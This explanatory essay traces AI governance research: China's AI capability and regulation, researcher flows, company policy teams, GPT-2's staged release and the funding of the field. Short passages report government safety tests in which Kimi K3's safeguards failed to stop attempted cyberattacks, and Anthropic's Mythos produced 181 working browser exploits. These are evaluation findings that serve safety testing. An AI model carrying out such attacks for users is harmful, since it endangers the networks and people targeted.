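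Ding's measures included China's share of the world's semiconductor production, which was 4%, and its FPGA makers' share of funding in their industry, which was 7.6%. He concluded that China had about half of America's AI capability, at a time when many news reports described an arms race that China might win.

China led only in data, which Baidu's chief operating officer, Qi Lu, considered the decisive driver. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level. His figures imply a factor of about 5.2.

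Ding called the index a first estimate and said the relative sizes mattered more than the exact scores. Some measures were very unstable. China received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017 but only 11.3% in 2016, and using the 2016 figure would lower its score from 17 to 14. Chip production is also a poor measure of the chips a country can use, since Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's. If Ding had counted supercomputers instead, the two countries would have been almost equal on hardware, with 159 and 168 of the world's 500 fastest, although few of those machines suited AI. The number of phone users is also weak evidence of whether a company has the right data for a particular system.

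The report's account of Chinese politics has held up better than its scores. Ding traced the main features of the 2017 plan to a 2006 science plan, though many Western readers treated the 2017 plan as the beginning of Chinese AI policy. He also noted that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Fifteen government offices shared responsibility for carrying out the plan, and the science ministry was competing with other agencies for control of it, so Ding rejected the idea of a single, top-down strategy.

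Ding also challenged the common belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety. He translated parts of a 2017 book calling for "strong regulations" on AI, written by Tencent's research institute and a government think tank. But he found little contact between Chinese researchers and Western safety researchers. Of more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, only one worked at a Chinese institution.

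### From translation to diffusion

In 2018 Ding started ChinAI, a newsletter in which he translates and comments on Chinese writing about AI. Much of it comes from journalists, engineers and academics, so readers can follow arguments within China as well as official policy. CSET later set up a permanent translation team, which produced the hundreds of translated documents described earlier. Such a team can also translate the dull standards and budget documents that an individual might skip, which show whether officials are carrying out a plan.

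CSET's language skills also gave researchers access to new kinds of evidence. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy searched about 66,000 purchasing records that the PLA had published in 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. These contracts added to Kania's work on what strategists hoped for by showing some of what the PLA was buying, including tools for intelligence analysis and for predicting equipment failures.

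Ding's own work shifted from measuring who was ahead to studying how technologies spread. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy matters more than inventing it first. Britain and Germany produced many of the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through more industries, and its productivity pulled ahead. Ding found that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than on measures of diffusion, such as how widely businesses use cloud computing. Observers who count papers and famous companies will therefore overestimate China's power.

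If he is right, a country should worry less about a rival's best model and more about whether its own ordinary firms employ people who can use AI. The theory is based on a few industrial revolutions that each took decades. It would be a poor guide if the first country to build a very powerful system could quickly gain a military advantage, as in many models of an AI race.

### Counting researchers

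MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, measured talent by looking at who wrote the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) covered the 2019 conference, and MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the one in 2022. The table includes figures from two later accounts of the data, ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) and Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

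| Share of researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20%: first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Top 20%: working in the US | 59% | 42% |
| Top 20%: working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Top 2%: originally from the US | 35% | 28% |
| Top 2%: originally from China | 10% | 26% |

The American share fell partly because the conference grew from 1,428 papers to 2,671. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States still rose by about a third, while the number in China rose almost fivefold.

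The 2020 edition also estimated that if immigration policy forced out every researcher who had come from China, the United States would lose 29% of its top researchers and two thirds of its lead over China. This estimate assumes that all of them would return to China, although some would probably move to Canada or Europe.

Most of the Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the first edition, and Sophie Zhuang, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, looked up the 100 Chinese researchers in the 2019 sample who had worked at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three elsewhere. The count treats all researchers equally, but the ten include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

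Younger researchers are more likely to stay in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of researchers at the 2025 conference with a first degree from China had stayed there, more than twice the 2019 share. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers who wrote the main papers of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. American visa policy can therefore do less to slow Chinese AI than MacroPolo's 2020 estimate might suggest.

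### A state-led race or a policy argument?

People who see a state-led race can point to the 2030 target, the policy of sharing technology between companies and the army, and government funding. Ding reported that Chinese government investment funds aimed to raise 3.3 trillion yuan in 2016, compared with 2.2 trillion for private funds. The science ministry chose four companies to lead national work on self-driving cars, smart cities, medical imaging and speech. More than 35 technology companies had set up Communist Party committees to check that their work served the Party's aims.

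The same report provides much of the evidence for fragmentation. None of the 911 government funds had yet sold an investment successfully, and recruitment programmes had mostly failed to bring the best scientists home. Companies and cities often used the plan to get money for what they already wanted to do.

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan traced the origins of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. He compared the process to a funnel, in which social problems and Party ideology set the general direction, scholars and companies argue over the details, and ministries compete to write the final text. The algorithm rules, for example, protect delivery drivers because Chinese journalists had exposed how apps pushed drivers to speed.

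The generative AI rules changed even more. A draft of April 2023 required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can guarantee. After criticism from Chinese academics and companies, the final version in July called for effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted systems that the public could not use. Beijing's decision to impose such rules shows that it cared about more than winning a race, and its changes to the draft suggest that control was not its only aim either.

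Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, documented technical work on AI safety in China. Its founder, Brian Tse, had advised Ding on the safety passages of his report. Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China* (2023), which it has since updated, covers Chinese research on making models safe as well as regulation, company practices and the views of leading scientists. The series made it much harder to claim that China had no safety research, though a count of papers does not show whether developers use the results. Concordia works with Chinese companies, so it has access that foreigners lack but also a reason to be tactful.

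*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This gives some reason to doubt that China's AI rules prevent such misuse. China does regulate AI, but its rules deal mainly with what a system tells the public, and a model can meet censorship requirements and still help with hacking.

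The two views are more compatible than their supporters suggest, because a government can set a national goal while its ministries fight over how to reach it. The view that policymaking is fragmented is better supported for everyday policy up to 2023. It is a weaker guide to what China's leaders would do if they came to see advanced AI as decisive for their survival, because they could then overrule the ministries.

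### How far behind?

Early estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI were wrong in both directions. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that China might catch up in about five years, according to the NZ Herald. In 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind.

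That estimate was soon outdated. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to a reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. CAISI has since tested several Chinese models and found that each trailed the leading American models, but usually by months. It put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The British institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), estimated that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

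The British and American testers disagreed with Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was comparable to the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of exploiting browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

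Estimates of how many months China trails the United States do not explain why the gap is small. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire put China six to eight months behind and argued that it was relying more on American technology. He cited White House statements that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data from "distillation", in which a developer queries a rival's model a huge number of times and trains its own on the answers. Ding's index did not include this kind of data, but he had identified hardware as China's weakest driver, and it still is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing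 power overseas.

The current gap between Chinese and American models may be the wrong measure for anyone who wants American companies to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's capability into what it produces at home and what it gets from the United States. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less new work to copy and might slow down too. How quickly they would catch up depends on the domestic part, which is much harder to estimate.

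### Less access to China

The evidence has become harder to collect as demand for it has grown. In 2023 Chinese data providers restricted foreign access to academic papers and company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that think-tank studies based on such records, including CSET's, had helped prompt the restrictions. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that nobody could accurately measure how far the Chinese military had adopted AI. MacroPolo has also closed, so its tracker is no longer updated.

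Political pressure on students and scientists has similar effects. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa delays for Chinese students since 2018 and prosecutions of Chinese scientists in the United States, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Such researchers have the language skills and contacts needed to study China's AI policy, but maintaining those contacts now carries more personal risk.

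Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which has given outsiders one new source of evidence. Anyone with enough chips can test these models without a visa or access to a Chinese database. Tests show what a model can do, but not who paid for it, which ministry objected to it, or what its developers plan to build next.

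## What did policy researchers inside AI companies do before 2023?

From about 2017, some governance researchers joined AI companies, where they could see plans and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see, and could sometimes influence the companies' decisions. But they depended on the companies they studied for their salaries, their data and permission to publish.

### The teams

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, ran OpenAI's policy team. Brundage joined the team from FHI in 2018, a few months after the release of the malicious-use report he had led. His research covered the good and bad uses of AI and how to develop it responsibly, according to Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*. The team also dealt with governments, and Clark testified before Congress in June 2019.

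DeepMind announced its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led it, and Bostrom was one of its outside advisers. The unit planned to study topics such as privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI. Dafoe joined DeepMind in 2021 and built a group that worked on strategy for advanced AI, which was closer to his Oxford agenda. He also helped write the 2023 comparison of four possible international bodies.

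Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former colleagues. He led its policy work, while a group under Deep Ganguli studied how large models affect society.

Google and Microsoft already sold AI to millions of customers, so their teams worked mostly on the accountability of systems in use. Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Its Ethical AI team, led by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, studied bias and proposed "model cards", short documents that describe a model's uses and flaws. Microsoft set up an advisory committee on AI ethics in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, which wrote internal rules and reviewed sensitive projects.

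### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could often write a page of coherent prose, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, training data and training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate online abuse, spam and phishing.

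OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that everyone would have more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI thanked governance researchers, including Dafoe, Ding, Tse and Calo, for comments on a draft of the announcement.

In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions over time and looking for effects after each one.

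| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI also gave unreleased versions to four research partners. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's articles. In one group, 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the model's better samples. The Cornell researchers later compared the model's sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain from the third version to the full model made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

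The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise the model's writing after the model was retrained on a specialised subject.

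OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which is much less useful than it sounds when people write most of the text being checked. Suppose a website checks a million posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 950 of the machine's posts but also wrongly flag about 50,000 human ones. In its August follow-up, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

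The follow-up also reported that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2. Some of them, including a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, held back their own large models, so OpenAI's example had some influence. But Nvidia had already trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat.

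### Publicity, or a blow to open science?

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The company had briefed selected journalists before the announcement and let a few news outlets try a demonstration, but most scientists could not examine the model. The Next Web complained that an accurate headline would have said only that OpenAI had improved a text generator.

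Others objected on behalf of open science, since researchers usually share their models so that others can check and build on the results. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described the announcement as the end of the company's love affair with open source. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, a 2019 fast.ai post, argued for release because its author thought that side had received little careful attention, but it didn't claim to know the right answer.

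Defenders of the decision replied that fake text was a new kind of problem. Photoshop had not destroyed trust in photographs, but The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

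The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself. The full model has been public since November 2019, and the feared widespread abuse never happened. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the fear "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", in which the company releases systems and learns from how people use them.

OpenAI's account of why it was cautious about GPT-2 is less convincing. Its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the caution to an old assumption that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage replied that this assumption had played no part in the decision, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He worried that this account would lead the company to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before delaying a release. The 2019 announcement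 supports him, since it discusses spam, fake news and publication norms but does not mention a sudden leap.

The critics' worry about openness also proved justified. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until 2025. But releasing a model can serve a company's interests as much as withholding one. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email later came out in court, and the developer Simon Willison reproduced it (Willison, 2026).

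Staged release has practical limits too. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that useful research on a model's effects takes weeks, months or years, but the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered limited access. Outside testers may also soften their findings for fear of losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, therefore proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

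Most companies later preferred to add safeguards and then release their models, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair security flaws. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. In one test of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier Anthropic model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public that June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused Anthropic of manipulating the media as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. The publicity was certainly valuable, but that doesn't make the test results less worrying.

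### A promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 warned that safety concerns would lead the company to publish less. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In the 2013 race model, the leader neglects safety because the follower might overtake it. A leader that could trust the follower to step aside could take every precaution. OpenAI promised in its Charter to step aside for a rival with the right values, but the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival had the right values, when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

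Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat the promise, as Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. The Charter was still on the company's website that June, so its status is unclear.

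### From principles to evidence

By 2020 most large AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the companies followed them. Brundage organised a response with researchers at Cambridge and the Montreal institute Mila. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google, FHI, CSET and RAND. It compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, standards and inspections rather than on the aircraft maker's advertising.

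"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called for developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that evidence could show to be probably true or false. One example would be "an outside team spent a month trying to misuse this model, and here are its results". A statement like "we care about safety" would not qualify. The report recommended ten steps under three headings.

| Type | Mechanisms | What they could make possible |
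|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Outside audits; red teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse a system); rewards for reporting bias and safety flaws; sharing of incidents | An auditor checks a company's safety tests |
| Software | Records of how developers built and used a system; research on how models work internally; methods that protect private data | An investigator traces the cause of a self-driving car crash |
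| Hardware | Secure chips; precise measurement of compute; computing power for academics | A university repeats a company's experiment |

Brundage and colleagues also hoped that companies would feel less pressure to cut corners if they could check that their competitors were being careful. Arms control verification is based on the same reasoning. They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments would still have to give developers the right incentives.

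Companies have most widely adopted the recommendations they could carry out alone. They now routinely red-team models before launch, but independent audits still depend largely on a company's willingness to give auditors access.

### What Anthropic's researchers could see

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explained why a developer can confidently spend millions on a model without knowing what it will be able to do. Scaling laws predict a model's average error but not when it will acquire a particular ability. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of three-digit additions, while the 13-billion-parameter version solved 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version solved 80%.

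Researchers at Stanford later argued that such jumps partly reflect how people score the answers. If a model must get three digits right and has a 20% chance on each, it solves 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the problems. At 43% per digit it solves 8%, and at 93% it solves 80%. The underlying skill may therefore have grown steadily. This makes abilities easier to forecast in principle, but only if someone measures the right skill in advance.

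A developer may not think to test a language model for a particular harmful use, because people can ask it to do almost anything. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues asked Anthropic's models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, though they believe nobody should use a language model for this. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program designed for the task. When the researchers told the model each defendant's race, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the model for this task, so a review limited to its intended uses would have missed the problem.

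The experiment shows the advantage of working inside a company. The largest language models that anyone could download for free at the time had about 20 billion parameters, while Anthropic's researchers could compare a series of models above and below that size. They recommended giving academics more computing power for such work. Although their own company was building these models, they also said that profit, scientific interest and prestige would push companies to release models they did not fully understand.

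### Could they criticise their employers?

In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google was developing for its own products. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from the internet, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google wouldn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google ended her employment immediately. It said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

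Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Authors can usually answer that kind of criticism by revising a draft, and an academic conference accepted the paper after peer review. Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a protest. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential files outside the company.

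Companies rarely dismiss researchers, but they can also influence research less visibly by choosing which projects to fund. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly focused on training and testing models before release, and almost all recent work on ethics and bias came from the universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion, or medical and financial uses.

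Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid findings that could hurt sales. But the universities' share was only 6%, so commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Access to data may also matter, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong.

Staff also moved frequently between companies and the institutes that studied them. Besides Brundage and Dafoe, O'Keefe went from FHI to OpenAI and later to the Institute for Law & AI, while Toner of CSET sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. These connections helped institutes understand how companies made decisions and brought companies people who had thought about extreme risks. They also meant that researchers who criticised a company might have friends there or later work for it.

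### What became of the teams

Google reorganised its work on responsible AI under a new head, Marian Croak, in 2021, and Gebru founded an independent institute. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off a team that had helped designers apply its AI principles to products, though it kept the Office of Responsible AI. Clark has led a new research unit, the Anthropic Institute, since March 2026.

OpenAI lost many of its safety and policy staff. In 2024 it dissolved a team working on how to control superintelligence. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the company never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that year and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Nolan, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in August that nearly half of the staff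 who had worked on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left. Brundage left that October because he wanted more independence, and OpenAI disbanded the group he had advised on preparing for AGI. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the outside audits he had recommended six years earlier.

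## Who paid for AI governance research?

Brundage left OpenAI partly for independence, but researchers outside AI companies also need funding. In the 2010s, few governments or universities would pay for work on the politics of advanced AI. Most of the money came from foundations and a few rich individuals, many of whom had made their fortunes in technology.

AI governance research had very little funding before 2015. Sandberg puts FHI's initial support from the Oxford Martin School at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. FHI later received £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether the catastrophe models that insurers share could cause a crisis across the industry. The money paid for staff, but the project had little to do with AI.

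### The first grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied for the first round of grants, for which FLI had set aside about $6 million.

Open Philanthropy, which had worked closely with FLI on the competition, added $1,186,000 because it thought there would be more good proposals than the existing money could fund. It wanted the extra research and feared that rejection would discourage able academics from working in a new field. Its money was also more flexible. Musk required FLI to spend his evenly over three years, which made it hard to support shorter projects.

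FLI chose 37 projects, many of them technical. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the largest grant was £1 million for a joint centre where FHI and CSER would study AI policy as well as technical safety. Most awards were far smaller. Grace (2015) announced in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her forecasting project had received $49,310, enough to keep one part-time researcher on for another year.

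In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects, gave Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre. The trust had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to the University of Cambridge (2015). The grant was to last ten years, at about £1 million a year, and Cambridge shared it with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

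The accountability side of the field got its first large fund in January 2017. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) announced $27 million for the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder set up, each promised $10 million. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each. The funders argued that algorithms already influenced which news people read and which loans they could get, and that engineers and companies should not shape such systems alone.

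Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million of the fund's first $7.6 million, for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving cars. Seven other organisations shared the rest, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. They included AI Now and the Leverhulme Centre, so the two literatures had a few funders in common. However, the centre's grant was for a near-term problem, explaining automated decisions under new European privacy law.

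### Why Open Philanthropy paid for people

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's early work on AI concentrated on building institutions and training experts, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

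Luke Muehlhauser, who handled many of the governance grants, explained the thinking behind them in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). He began with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger. In 1991 one of its members, Ash Carter, presented a report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president. Carter then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' staff. The resulting programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals, and by 2013 it had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

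The story appeals to philanthropists because a foundation's modest grant preceded a huge public programme. It is weaker evidence that the grant caused the programme, because the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, by Carter's own account, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote. Muehlhauser offered the story only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and warned readers not to infer that AI was like loose nuclear weapons or urgently needed arms control.

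Carter's task force also had a clear goal, to secure the weapons, while Muehlhauser did not know which AI policies to want. Tighter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or they might move development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less of a fight over scarce resources, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe. He called this "sign uncertainty" because it was unclear even whether a policy would help or harm.

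He used a calculation to show why it matters. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 each. Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures. This approach works well when failed grants only waste money, but much less well when they can do harm.

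This reasoning is a case for funding researchers and institutions rather than campaigns for particular laws. A research centre can find out which policies help and change its advice when the evidence changes, whereas a law is hard to undo. Muehlhauser therefore prioritised research on how AI might develop, training for newcomers, and better advice for governments and companies. He was also willing to support specific goals he had come to think were beneficial, such as better ways of making sure an AI system is reliable.

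A funder who pays for an institution still cannot be sure whether the money will do good or harm, since the institution may later persuade a government to do something harmful. The funder is postponing the choice of policy and leaving it to people they trust.

His list of grants made at least partly for governance had 37 entries from 2015 to 2020, 17 of them from 2020. He guessed that 22 went almost entirely to governance. These supported Dafoe at Yale and later at Oxford, researchers at RAND, CNAS and CSIS, and scholarships. Most of the others funded organisations such as FHI and 80,000 Hours, where governance was a smaller part of the work. The list also included OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to which Open Philanthropy had promised $30 million in 2017.

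### The large grants

Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and a much larger award the next year. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the second award as the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI would get £6 million immediately and most of the rest as it hired staff. The money covered biosecurity and a training programme as well as AI, and Muehlhauser put the share for AI governance below 35%.

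Tying the money to recruitment was a sensible way to avoid overfunding a small institute, but when the faculty later froze hiring, a large part of the award went unspent.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years, an average of $11 million a year, to launch CSET. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017.

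Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy expected officials to face more and more decisions about AI that nobody could foresee in detail, so it wanted good advisers in place beforehand. It also thought that people in national security paid too much attention to staying ahead of rivals and too little to accidents and arms races. Matheny's reputation in government was another major reason.

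Open Philanthropy also worried that useful advice might be impossible so early, and that CSET might encourage premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. It would have to reconsider its support if Matheny, CSET's founder, left. He left in 2021, after Open Philanthropy had given CSET a further $8 million that January. In August it gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years, so it had evidently come to trust the institution as well as its founder. The three grants total about $102 million.

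Grants to other groups were much smaller. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* lists $450,000 for GovAI in May 2020, to host two senior researchers and a postdoc. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy granted $2.5 million over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. Good Ventures records another $3 million for general support from 2023.

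In March 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the Carnegie Endowment $597,717 for a project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan, who traced how China makes its AI rules. Sheehan won a further $443,732 through an open competition three years later, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. Sometimes Open Philanthropy paid only for planning, as when it gave CNAS $24,350 to work out what AI governance projects CNAS might do.

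### Other private and public money

Jaan Tallinn, who had provided CSER's early funding, became the field's other regular large donor. He makes most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of advisers to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. The fund gave GovAI $116,000 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, and $756,000 in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* shows that all but $60,000 of the 2025 sum came under a matching pledge. Such a pledge pays out as the recipient raises money from others, which gives the recipient a reason to find more donors.

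In 2022, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman, and his wife, Wendy, announced $125 million over five years for AI2050, a fellowship programme for academics working on hard problems in AI. Some fellows study governance, but most are scientists. Schmidt also backed the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology.

The Ford and MacArthur foundations mostly paid for work on accountability and civil rights. They were among the donors who gave Gebru $3.7 million to start her institute, DAIR, in 2021. In November 2023 they and eight other foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. A similar coalition, Humanity AI, promised $500 million over five years in October 2025. Critics of automated systems therefore had several large foundations to apply to and depended less on any one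 of them.

Governments contributed less to early research on extreme risks. The European Research Council gave FHI €2 million for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to spend $20 million on fairness in AI, which helped computer scientists and the ethics literature. Public money for research on advanced AI grew only after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The institute spent much of this on its own staff and computing, and little reached independent scholars.

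### The FTX collapse

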